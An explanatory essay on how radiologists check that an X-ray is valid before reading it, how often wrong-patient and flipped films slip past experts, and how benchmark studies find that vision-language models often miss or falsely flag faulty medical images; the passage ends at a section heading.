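# Teaching AI models to check that an input is valid before they answer

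## What do experts check before they judge, and why is it rarely written down?

An input check is a test of whether material is fit to judge, made before judging it. For example, a radiologist confirms that an X-ray belongs to the patient named on the request, and an analyst counts the rows of a table before averaging a column. AI models now do both kinds of work, and many learned it from what experts leave behind, mostly reports and answers, which seldom include the checks. Radiologists are explicitly taught their checks, so the checks are easiest to see in an example from radiology.

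In nearly everyone, the heart lies to the left. If a chest X-ray shows it on the right, somebody may have flipped the image left to right, the side marker (a small "R" or "L" that identifies the patient's right or left) may be wrong, or the film may belong to another patient. The heart may also really be on the right, a rare condition called dextrocardia, which can come with a mirror-image arrangement of the other organs (situs inversus). *Myocardial Perfusion SPECT Imaging in Dextrocardia with Situs Inversus* (Ayeni, Malan and colleagues, 2016) puts the full mirror image at 0.01% of live births. Labelling errors are more common than dextrocardia, according to Radiology Masterclass' *Dextrocardia with situs inversus*, a teaching page from an English hospital trust.

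The side marker is the obvious clue to whether an X-ray has been flipped, but it is less reliable than it looks. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes best practice as placing a lead marker in the X-ray beam before the exposure. The letter is then part of the image and reads backwards if someone flips it. A digital marker added afterwards reads correctly whichever way the image lies. Of the 400 images audited at an Australian children's hospital, 289 had a digital marker and only 88 had a lead one.

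The gas bubble in the stomach can rule out a flipped image but can't confirm one. The bubble normally sits on the left, below the heart, and flipping an image moves everything at once. If the heart is on the right and the bubble is still on the left, a flip can't explain it. Either the heart alone is reversed, as in one of the children pictured in *Diagnosis of Dextrocardia with a Pictorial Rendition of Terminology and Diagnosis*, or something has pushed it across. *Recurrent Hiatal Hernia Resulting in Rightward Mediastinal Shift* describes a patient who had earlier been diagnosed with dextrocardia, but a hernia had in fact displaced the heart. If the bubble is also on the right, the film fits a mirror-image patient and a flipped film of an ordinary patient equally well.

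At that point the reader has to look outside the image. Radiology Masterclass shows two similar films, one of true dextrocardia and one that a radiographer had flipped and mislabelled. Feeling each patient's chest showed that the heart was beating on the right in the first patient and on the left in the second. *Spurious dextrocardia*, a case on the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, describes a film that someone had saved back to front and then marked on the wrong side. Only the patient's earlier images revealed the error.

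Two errors can also hide a real abnormality. *Situs inversus on flipped and incorrectly labelled chest x-ray* (Knipe, 2014) describes a 30-year-old woman whose organs really were reversed. Her film had been archived as a mirror image with the wrong label, so the reversals cancelled out and the heart appeared where a reader expects it. The clues were heart-monitor leads that seemed to be on the wrong side of her chest and a film from nine months earlier.

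*Suspected clinical-radiological discord* (Tombe, 2013) describes a 17-year-old boy in Zimbabwe who had jaundice. A junior doctor heard no breath sounds over his lower left chest, which suggested fluid there, but the X-ray was reported as normal. The consultant wondered whether it was another patient's X-ray, and he examined the boy again before deciding on a repeat. He found the heartbeat on the right and what seemed to be the liver on the left. The X-ray was the boy's own, and when oriented properly it showed the heart and stomach bubble on the right. Its label was correct but unclear.

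### The radiologist's list and the analyst's

A short routine would catch most of this. Radiology Masterclass's *Chest X-ray Systematic Approach* begins with the patient's identity, the date and time, the side marker and the projection (whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or front to back). The companion page, *Chest X-ray Quality*, covers what the film includes, how the patient was turned, how deeply the patient breathed in, the exposure, and stray objects. King's College London teaches students to count six ribs at the front, compare the distances from the spine to the inner ends of the two collarbones, and look for the spine behind the heart.

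Data analysts have a list of their own, and it runs parallel to a surprising degree.

| What is in doubt | Chest X-ray | Table of data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name, ID number and date of birth match the request | The file is the expected one, in the expected version |
| Time | Date, and the hour if there are several films that day | Dates fall within the period in question |
| Kind | Body part and projection | Columns hold what their headings name, in the stated units |
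| Orientation | Side marker | Plus and minus signs, order of categories |
| Completeness | Tips and bases of both lungs are visible | Row count is right; missing values are few and marked as missing |
| Distortion | Rotation, breath, exposure | Values fall within a possible range |
| Intruders | Objects that are not part of the patient | Duplicate records |

A failure on either list can change the answer. A patient turned to the left can appear to have an enlarged heart, according to the review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*. A shallow breath can hide emphysema, because emphysema shows up as an overfilled lung. *Retaking assessment system based on the inspiratory state of chest X-ray image* shows emphysema that is visible on a full breath but easy to overlook on a shallow one. In a table, mixing pounds with kilograms in a weight column makes the average meaningless.

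### Knowing without telling

One explanation for why experts rarely write down their checks is that they cannot put them into words. Polanyi (1962) gave the classic account in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance but cannot explain how. Polanyi distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. The cyclist relies on many small muscle movements, and if she turned her whole attention to them, she could no longer ride. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis was similar. Textbooks list the symptoms, but students learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, under a teacher. In *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026) make the same case for today's medical schools, arguing that teachers are often unaware of how much they know.

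To measure how much experts leave unsaid, researchers filmed three of them teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps (*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, 2014). The experts left out 71% of the knowledge steps and 73% of the decision steps. The researchers then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out unspoken steps. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* includes among these methods observation, thinking aloud during the task, probing questions afterwards and the review of critical incidents. Prompting raised the share of steps that the experts described from 44% to 66%. The sample was small, and the full list also came from interviews with surgeons. Any step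 that no surgeon thought to mention would be missing from it, so the true omissions may be larger.

Radiologists check the input early and quickly. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020) summarises a model that Harold Kundel built from eye-tracking, in which the radiologist first takes in the type, quality and perspective of the image and only then scans for features. Yoon and colleagues asked seven students and four physicians to think aloud while reading children's elbow X-rays. They sorted the comments into four categories: overall impression, purposeful search, application of rules, and comparison with an earlier case. None of these is a check of the image itself. That may be because the check happens too quickly for people to put it into words, or because the researchers had picked the images and there was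 little to check.

Still, tacit knowledge seems to be only part of the explanation. Counting six ribs is easy to describe, unlike balancing on a bicycle, and any medical student can recite the list of checks. The tacit part is probably the sense that a film looks odd, which makes a reader go back to the marker or the old images. Knipe advises against dismissing something that is "not quite right", which is hard to turn into a rule.

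### Why training data omit the checks

The simpler reason is that nobody asked. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray wants to know about pneumonia, and a sentence confirming that the film shows the right patient would only tell her what she already assumed. A passed check doesn't change the answer, so the writer leaves it out. An answer key contains only the answer, so it doesn't record the check either. A form can prompt experts to write the check down. The reading form in *Radiological Findings in Young Children Investigated for Tuberculosis in Mozambique* starts with the quality of the film. But it ends with a verdict, "consistent with tuberculosis" or not, and the verdict is the part a dataset would most naturally keep.

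Failed checks go unrecorded for a different reason, which is that people fix the problem first. In Radiopaedia's back-to-front case, the reader alerted the radiographer, who corrected the image, which then looked like any other. Fabian (2005), in *Knowing right from left on X-rays*, writes that conflicts between the requested side and the marked side come up every day, and that radiologists usually settle them by questioning the technologist. The archive doesn't record these conversations.

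Then dataset builders clean up what remains. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) assembled several hundred thousand X-rays. Two radiologists corrected the body-part label on 3.9% of the images from one hospital and 12.8% from another. The team dropped 22 corrupted images, 84 whose projection nobody could determine and 6 with no birth year, and entered gender as "unknown" where a patient's records contradicted one another on it. These are the analyst's checks, done well, and they remove the faults before training starts. *Vascular pedicle width in acute lung injury* went further and used measurements only from films that at least three of five readers had scored as satisfactory.

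A model trained on such material is given a very large number of images, each paired with a finding. It can learn from these pairs which finding is likely for an image that has already passed the checks, but almost nothing about the right output for an image that would have failed.

Barry and colleagues found 22 images without a side marker and one with a wrong marker, and the radiologists' written reports mentioned none of these faults. The audit doesn't show whether the radiologists overlooked the faults or noticed them but didn't report them. Either way, a model trained on these images and reports would learn to report on an unmarked film as if the marker were there.

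However, general-purpose models also train on web text, where teaching pages spell out the checks, so a model may well be able to list them on request. It may still not run them on a film that nobody has called suspect. Only tests with faulty images can show whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, do so.

### What counts as invalid, and what to do about it

An input is invalid if it cannot support the requested answer because it is wrong, mislabelled, damaged, contradictory or missing. A hard case differs because the evidence is there. If a fracture on an X-ray is so faint that half of all readers miss it, a better reader would still find it. The X-ray is also valid when a reader lacks the knowledge to interpret it, since a colleague could answer from the same image.

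Unfamiliar cases are the easiest to confuse with invalid ones. The X-ray of Tombe's patient was valid, although it showed anatomy that most doctors will rarely see. Knipe's film looked ordinary but was wrong. A system that flagged whatever was unusual would tend to stop Tombe's film and let Knipe's through. A more useful test is whether the best possible reader, given only the same input and taking it at face value, would still go wrong or have no answer. If so, the remedy is a different input.

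Radiologists make a similar distinction when they classify their own mistakes. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme of twelve types, based on 1,269 errors. It has separate types for a visible finding that the reader missed (42% of the errors), a finding misread for lack of knowledge, and a finding missed because of the limits of the examination. The last type is the closest to an invalid input, but it is broader, because even a flawless X-ray can fail to show a small tumour. The doctor then needs another kind of scan.

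Validity also depends on the question. A film that cuts off the bottom of the lungs cannot be used to rule out fluid there, but it may still show a broken collarbone. Radiopaedia's *Assessment of chest x-ray technical adequacy* notes that poor technique rarely prevents a reading altogether, though it should lower the reader's confidence.

If the question can still be answered despite a fault, the reader can proceed and state the limitation. Radiology Masterclass also advises against throwing away a poor film because it may show something life-threatening. The reader can also ask for more information. When an image shows the heart on the right, Radiopaedia's *Situs inversus* recommends checking the marker, then asking the technician whether the image was flipped, then calling the patient in for an ultrasound scan. If asking does not resolve the matter, the reader can decline to answer, which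 is called abstention. This is useful only if the reader also reports what is wrong with the input, because otherwise nobody knows what to replace.

The remaining response is to correct the input and say so, but experts can easily forget to say so. In a typical example from Fabian, a busy emergency doctor writes "left" on the request for a patient with an injured right hand. The technologist notices, X-rays the right hand and marks it correctly, but does not record the change. The radiologist now has a request for one hand and a film of the other, and cannot tell which is wrong. The patient may have to come back from home for a second X-ray.

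## How often do experts themselves miss a faulty input?

Radiologists learn these checks as students, but they often miss films that would fail one. The most direct evidence comes from an Emory University study, *Increasing rate of detection of wrong-patient radiographs* (Tridandapani, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2013). The researchers made 88 pairs of chest X-rays from 34 patients, each pair consisting of a recent film and an earlier one for comparison. Ten radiologists read 20 pairs each, unaware that two to four of the pairs combined films from different people. They caught 3 of the 24 mismatches (12.5%). They then read another 20 pairs each, this time with photographs of the patient taken at the same time as the X-rays. Without being told what the photographs were for, they caught 16 of 25 mismatches (64%).

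*Minimizing Patient Misidentification Errors in Radiology with Digital Photographs* (Tridandapani, 2012) gives a fuller account. Only one of the ten readers reported any mismatches in the first session. The reading form asked about image quality, lines and tubes, and whether the patient had improved or worsened, with a space for other comments. The question about improvement makes sense only if both films show the same patient, and a reader who thought they showed different patients could say so only under "other comments".

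Some of the mismatches were obvious. In one pair, the earlier film showed metal hardware from an operation on the left side of the chest, and the film from the next day did not. When the researchers showed the readers what they had missed, all of them said they had attributed the differences to surgery between the two films. That was a reasonable guess, because the films came from a heart surgery unit. The readers had apparently seen the evidence of a mismatch and explained it away. Differences between the photographs were harder to dismiss, because surgery couldn't explain a different face, but some readers who noticed two different faces assumed that the software had attached the wrong photograph.

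Tridandapani then repeated the experiment with five other radiologists. Before the second session he told them that the photographs were there to help them recognise patients and follow lines and tubes, but not that any pairs were mismatched. They caught none of 20 mismatches without photographs and 17 of 18 (94%) with them. They raised one false alarm in 82 correctly matched pairs. The groups were small, but the explanation probably helped, because in the first group one reader had ignored the photographs, thinking they were a distraction, and two had used them only to check lines and tubes.

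Two chest specialists had rated five of the mismatched pairs as easy to spot from the films alone. In 12 cases across both groups, the same reader saw one of these pairs both with and without photographs. Readers missed the mismatch in all 12 cases without photographs and caught it in 11 with them.

Every reader saw the photographs second, so practice could explain part of the gain. A later study avoided that problem by randomly assigning 90 radiologists to read ten pairs each, either with or without photographs. They detected 31% of mismatches (9 of 29) without photographs and 77% (23 of 30) with them, and took about a minute per pair either way. Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019) present the three results together in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*. Radiologists without photographs caught between none and a third of the swapped films, which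 is the standard to use for a model that has not been warned about faulty inputs.

It may be a generous standard. At least one pair in ten was mismatched in the first two experiments, far more than in a hospital, and Tridandapani expects radiologists to catch an even smaller share when errors are rare. On the other hand, the films carried no names. This fairly imitates a film filed under the wrong name, because the name then matches the request, but the experiments don't measure how often radiologists catch a name that doesn't match.

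### How often are real films wrong?

Estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers look for errors in different ways. Researchers at Emory searched the reports of 1.7 million examinations for the phrases "wrong patient" and "incorrect patient". AuntMinnie's *Portable x-ray tops list of near-miss errors in radiology* (2015) breaks down the 67 cases they found. In 35, a technologist had imaged the wrong patient or the images had ended up in another patient's folder. In the other 32, the images were filed correctly, but the radiologist had dictated the report from another patient's images. Only the first 35 are invalid inputs in the sense used here.

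Field, in *Adapting Verification Processes to Prevent Wrong Radiology Events*, counted the events that Pennsylvania hospitals reported to the state's patient safety agency. Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, relied much less on self-reporting. They counted imaging orders that a clinician had withdrawn and quickly re-entered for a different patient, plus the few cases in which the wrong patient had received radiation. The 151 errors were in orders rather than films, and staff intercepted 148 of them. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, are developing software to match patients across films. They cite a misfiling rate of 0.075% at one hospital but don't give the number of films it is based on.

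Faulty side markers are much more common than wrong-patient errors. In *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use in a pediatric medical imaging department*, Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020) audited the same children's hospital as Barry and colleagues had and found four images with no marker and four with a marker on the wrong side. In earlier studies elsewhere, the share of images without a marker ranged from 1% to 40.8%.

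| Fault | Cases | Rate per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's images, or a report dictated from them | 67 of 1,717,713 examinations | 4 | AuntMinnie |
| Wrong patient, side or study | 993 in a year, in a state with over 16 million hospital studies a year | about 6 | Field |
| Imaging ordered for the wrong patient | 151 of 293,039 orders | 52 | Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues |
| Misfiled X-ray | Rate only | 75 | Ueda and Morishita |
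| Mislabelled or misidentified images, in two older studies | Samples of 48,800 and 93,000 | 260 and 730 | Tridandapani |
| Side marker missing or wrong, first audit | 23 of 400 images | 5,750 | Barry and colleagues |
| Side marker missing or wrong, second audit | 8 of 421 images | 1,900 | Chung and colleagues |

Barry and colleagues describe two cases from a neonatal intensive care unit in which chest X-rays without a side marker contributed to a drain going into the wrong side of the chest. One of the patients died. In their own audit, 11 of the 56 chest X-rays lacked a marker, as did about half of the examinations done with mobile machines, which are often used for the sickest patients.

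The low figures at the top of the table are lower bounds. A search of reports finds an error only if somebody noticed it, mentioned it rather than quietly correcting it, and used one of the two phrases. Counts of staff reports have a similar weakness, because they rise when people get into the habit of reporting. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, the number of reported incidents grew by about 21% a year over ten years, and imaging is unlikely to have become more dangerous at that rate.

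If Emory's radiologists noticed between 12.5% and 31% of swapped films in their daily work, as in the experiments, the 35 recorded cases would imply roughly 110 to 280 actual swaps. Even the higher figure would put the rate well below the misfiling rate that Ueda and Morishita cite. After Emory fitted cameras to its portable X-ray machines, staff noticed one wrong-patient error within the first 350 films and another shortly before the 8,000th. Two cases can't establish a rate, and portable chest X-rays had already accounted for most of the recorded mix-ups, but the cameras seem to have exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

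### Looking without seeing

The readers of the mismatched pairs saw the differences and found an innocent explanation for them. Experts can also fail to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

In the best-known radiology test of whether experts notice a faulty input, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

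Radiologists miss findings that matter to the patient, as well as absurd ones like a gorilla in a lung scan. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 the lymph nodes. Years of experience made no difference. In another study, only about a quarter of reports mentioned the extra rib on a CT scan taken for some other purpose.

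Hults and colleagues are cautious about calling these misses inattentional blindness. Strictly, the term requires that the viewer had no reason to expect the object, and a radiologist always has some reason to look for incidental disease. Several of the experiments also showed more than one odd object, so noticing the first could have put people on guard for the second. The distinction affects the remedy. If people miss things because they don't expect them, telling them what might be there should help.

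None of the scans was invalid either, since a radiologist could still search them for nodules. The lesson for input checks is that a competent reader absorbed in the question can look directly at something plainly wrong and not notice it.

### Do explicit checks help?

A comparison in the review by Hults and colleagues suggests that people are much more likely to find a problem when asked to look for it. Radiologists who did a routine reading of 60 patients' brain scans missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two other radiologists, who were told to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. But all 60 patients had lesions, so we can't tell from this comparison how many false alarms the instructions would produce in healthy patients. The radiologists were also looking for disease, not faulty images.

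The evidence on formal checklists and pauses before a procedure is weaker. In the United States, the main hospital accrediting body requires staff to confirm two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, but the 67 errors at Emory happened despite this rule. Reports to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority of imaging on the wrong patient or side, or of the wrong study, rose from 652 in 2009 to 993 in the year to June 2017. The rise could reflect more errors or more honest reporting. In Australia, a "correct patient, correct site and correct procedure" protocol became compulsory in operating theatres in 2004. *Recommendations for radiographers and radiation therapists drawn from an analysis of errors* reports that a version for imaging followed in 2008 but never became compulsory. It also reports about three times as many errors in diagnostic imaging as in radiotherapy, where staff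 often work in pairs and check each other. But radiotherapists carry out fewer procedures, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

After the first of the two marker audits, the hospital gave every radiographer personal lead markers and trained the staff. In the second audit, far fewer images lacked a marker, though the number with a wrong one rose from one to four. It is unclear how much the markers and training helped, because the hospital was also about to replace its image archive. The drop in missing markers also means that staff made fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they got better at catching them.

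A check can also fail because it isn't carried out. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* (Wick, Tridandapani and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in daily use at Emory, the camera system at first captured a photograph only 56% of the time on average. Some technologists worried about patients' privacy, or suspected that the hospital was monitoring them, and they pushed the trigger aside or unplugged the camera. After the team replaced the trigger with a microphone that responded to the X-ray machine's warning tone, the figure rose to 95%.

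Radiologists didn't have to look at the photographs, which sat at the end of the image series. In the second error that the cameras exposed, a trainee noticed that a woman's photograph did not match the one from six days before. The radiologist who had read the earlier film had never opened its photograph. To find out whose film it was, a technologist who recognised the room from the background of the photograph took the photograph to that ward, where a nurse identified the patient.

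### What a model would learn from this

A model that imitates radiologists' reports would copy their misses, but these would do little damage because, even at the misfiling rate of 75 per 100,000, fewer than one film in a thousand would teach it something false. A bigger problem is that few reports show a radiologist catching the error. The Emory archive contained 67 reports mentioning a wrong patient among 1.7 million examinations, or about one in 26,000. If Emory misfiled images at the rate that Ueda and Morishita cite, its archive would contain roughly 1,300 misfiled examinations, nearly all with reports that treat them as correctly filed.

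The model would also learn to explain differences away. In almost every real pair of films, a large change comes from surgery or illness, so "surgery" is nearly always the right answer and the model would gain little by considering others. An explicit check would instead compare features that surgery rarely alters. Tridandapani mentions earlier work that identified patients by the shape of the first ribs and the upper spine. He considered this too laborious for radiologists with a full day's films to read, but the labor matters much less for a computer.

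So an explicit check could well work better than the silent one, though the Emory experiments don't show how much of the gain would come from asking alone. The researchers never told anyone to look for mismatches without also giving them photographs, because they thought a warning would make the reading unrealistic. False alarms matter too. Suppose a checker matched Tridandapani's second group, catching 94% of wrong-patient films and raising a false alarm on one valid film in 82. With 75 misfiled films in every 100,000, it would catch about 71 and raise some 1,200 false alarms, or 17 for each error caught. The false-alarm rate rests on one mistake by one reader, so the true ratio could be much better or much worse. But a check that runs on every film needs a false-alarm rate far lower than a test on 82 valid films can establish.

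## Do vision-language models notice a wrong, flipped or damaged medical image?

Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 often missed wrong, flipped or damaged medical images even when researchers told them to look, and many also reported faults in images that had none. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test, showed 17 models grids of four or nine medical images and asked them to find the image that did not belong, or to answer that there wasn't one. The odd image might be an abdomen among chests, a side view among front views, a flipped image, or one with a texture pasted in from another type of scan.

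The 1,880 tasks fall into five tiers. The last two columns give the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that did best overall, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Tier | Images per grid | Tasks (of which clean) | Typical fault | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 440 (165) | Wrong orientation or type of scan | 68.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 480 (180) | Finer differences, more varied sources | 67.2% | 61.0% |
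| 3 | 9 | 360 (135) | One odd image among many, more types of scan | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 320 (120) | Wrong body part or viewpoint | 84.0% | 66.8% |
| 5 | Mixed | 280 (105) | Gross disease, or a mixture of scan types | 49.2% | 34.6% |

There are also five answer formats. In two, the model has to find the odd image and either pick its position from a list or write it. In another two, the model is given the position and has to pick or write a description of what is wrong. In the fifth, it answers yes or no about one highlighted image. The 705 clean grids are negative controls in which every image belongs, so the right answer is that nothing is odd.

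Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. Khan and colleagues don't explain who the expert was or how many tasks the expert did, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The most important result appears only when faulty and clean grids are scored separately.

| | Faulty grids | Clean grids | Picking a description | Writing a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% | 80.8% | 38.7% |
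| Pixtral-12B | 59.5% | 5.3% | 76.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% | 82.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% | 62.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% | 85.9% | 35.7% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.8% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 44.6% | 64.1% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% | 82.1% | 90.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer Alibaba model, got 68.9% of the faulty grids right but only 2.9% of the clean ones. It reported something wrong with nearly every grid, so its fault reports are almost uninformative. Even the models with the fewest false alarms raised them on more than a third of the clean grids. Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma raised fewer false alarms than most models but missed more than half of the faults, and Fleming-8B, another medical model, got only 5.3% of the clean grids right.

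The clean grids may overstate the problem somewhat. Khan and colleagues filled each grid with images from the same category, such as chest X-rays, rather than from one patient's study. Such images presumably differ in many harmless ways, and a model told to look for an odd one could flag any of these differences. They rarely misled the expert, but a model might still raise fewer false alarms on a real study.

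All 17 models did worse on the grids of nine images in tier 3 than on the grids of four in tier 2. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, fell from 56% to 33%. Khan and colleagues infer that models rely on a few striking cues instead of comparing every image with the rest. That is plausible, but a grid of nine also has more wrong positions to choose from, and tier 3 includes four types of scan while tier 2 has two, so the effect of grid size alone is unclear.

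The answer format affected the results almost as much as the images did. Fifteen of the models were better at picking a description of the fault than at writing one, usually by a wide margin. Strict marking of free text could explain part of this gap, although the human expert did better when writing. MedGemma showed the opposite pattern when locating the odd image, scoring 86.1% when it wrote the position and 23.6% when it picked from a list. A hospital could hardly rely on a check whose result depends so heavily on how the question is asked.

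### How far the odd-one-out test reaches

MedObvious is an easier test than unprompted detection, because it warns the models that an image might be odd. The radiologists who missed most of the swapped films at Emory had no such warning, so their results can't be compared with the expert's 88.4%.

The test may also be harder than real work in one way, or at least different from it. A single flipped X-ray has no correct neighbours to compare it with, so the reader has to look for other clues. A model could therefore do well on either grids or single films and badly on the other.

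Tier 5 also mixes input checks with diagnosis. Some of its odd images stand out because they show obvious disease, but an X-ray of a very sick patient is still a valid input. Tier 4 is closer to an input check, and most models did comparatively well on it, probably because the wrong body part changes how the whole image looks.

The other limitation is that the six proprietary models tested were all small or old by late 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how the best current models would do. However, newer models did not always do better. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 44.0%, well below its predecessor, mostly because of its false alarms.

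### Flipped images and unusual patients

In *Your other Left!* (2025), Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices, then asked four models questions such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. They told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, and all four models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

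The researchers then scored the left-right answers a second time, against textbook anatomy. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the image 51% of the time and the textbook 76% of the time. Pixtral showed a smaller difference in the same direction (51% and 57%), while the other two models, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, stayed close to chance on both measures.

Radiologists' use of "right" could justify some of GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't seem to explain all the results. Radiologists mean the patient's right, which doesn't change when someone flips the picture, so a model that followed this convention would match the textbook. However, the test also included questions about above and below, where the convention doesn't apply, and the overall scores were at chance too.

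A further experiment shows that GPT-4o could see where things were. When the researchers put letters on the organs and asked only whether one letter was below or beside another, it was right more than 85% of the time. When they kept the letters but included the organs' names in the question, it was right about 60% of the time. The names seem to have prompted it to answer from memory.

A flipped chest X-ray could get past a model in the same way. The heart appears on the right, but the model might answer "left" because that is where the heart usually is. It could make the same mistake with a patient whose heart really is on the right. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images of such patients. It matched 100 images of rare anatomy, including situs inversus, extra fingers and fused kidneys, with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. The questions were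 simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on.

Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students averaged 91% on ordinary anatomy and 83% on rare anatomy. The best model on the rare images, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 44% of them right, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 26%. Most of the wrong answers described a normal body. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models counted two in 96% of cases, and when a patient had more than five fingers, they counted five in 74%.

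These images are all valid, and an input check could mistake the patient's anatomy for an image error. But most of the models failed earlier, by reporting the heart on the left, so they missed the finding that would prompt a check for a flipped film.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning eight models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of them and lowered it by 6 in the eighth. Letting models reason for longer changed their scores on rare anatomy by no more than 4 points. Model size also made almost no difference. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 25.0%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 25.9%. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, the models used it for about 3% of images, no more often for rare anatomy than for ordinary anatomy.

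### Damaged, altered and swapped images

Models can do some input checks well when asked. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 models with separate questions about image quality, type of scan, body part, anatomy, disease and diagnosis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always recognised CT scans and X-rays as such, and it named the right body part on 88% of CT scans and 97% of X-rays. It identified the view shown in an X-ray 68% of the time, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

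How well Gemini recognised damage depended on the type. On CT scans with artificial noise, which makes the whole image grainy, it answered 99% of the questions correctly. On CT scans with artefacts, which are false patterns caused by the equipment or the patient's movement and can look like part of the body, it scored 64%, compared with 51% for guessing. On MRI artefacts it scored 45%, below the 55% for guessing.

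Zhou and colleagues also used an AI image editor to erase lesions (areas of disease) from scans. They showed models the original and edited scans side by side, told them which was which, and asked what kind of lesion had been removed. On CT scans, OpenAI's o3 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both below the 26% expected from guessing. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao, reached 49%. Yet in a separate task, o3 and Gemini diagnosed 52% and 71% of CT cases correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can name a disease without finding the evidence for it. They blame training on images paired with reports that give the diagnosis but omit the steps leading to it. The same omission leaves input checks out of the training data.

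The scores below chance call for caution. A model guessing blindly would score about 26%, so one that scores 16% over a hundred questions is probably choosing particular wrong answers. The options may have encouraged this. One example offers "lung nodule", "lung cancer" and "lung infections" as separate choices, and these can look alike on a single slice. The models may also have noticed that something was missing even though they couldn't name it.

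The trade-press article *Medical VLMs Falter Under Common Imaging Artefacts* reports a comparison of clean and degraded eye photographs, which suggests that models handle partial damage worse than severe damage. The best model or prompting method flagged about 78% of the photographs that were clearly too poor to read. This flagging did not help with photographs that were degraded but still readable, and weak artefacts cut some models' accuracy by more than 40%.

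Swapping in a different, undamaged image tests whether a model's answer depends on the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced each image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. This lowered the accuracy of small open models by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, but by 48 to 61 points on general questions about everyday pictures and charts. Part of the difference may arise because similar medical images often support the same answer to a question. But cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, which anyone would notice, reduced the base model's accuracy only from 56.5% to 43.8%.

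If a model's answers barely depend on the image, they will barely change when it is given the wrong patient's X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by covering up parts of X-rays. Models that worked from text alone were about as accurate as models that also received the image, so a high score doesn't prove that a model used the image. The extreme case, where no image is supplied, needs separate tests.

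Most of these experiments also gave the model no way to report a fault. Wolf and colleagues accepted only yes or no, and Zhou and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The scores therefore measure whether faults spoil the answers, not how often a model would mention a flipped or altered image in an ordinary conversation. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* found that four medical models gave confident wrong answers when the image was corrupted, the text was garbled or the two did not match.

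### Misleading text beside a sound image

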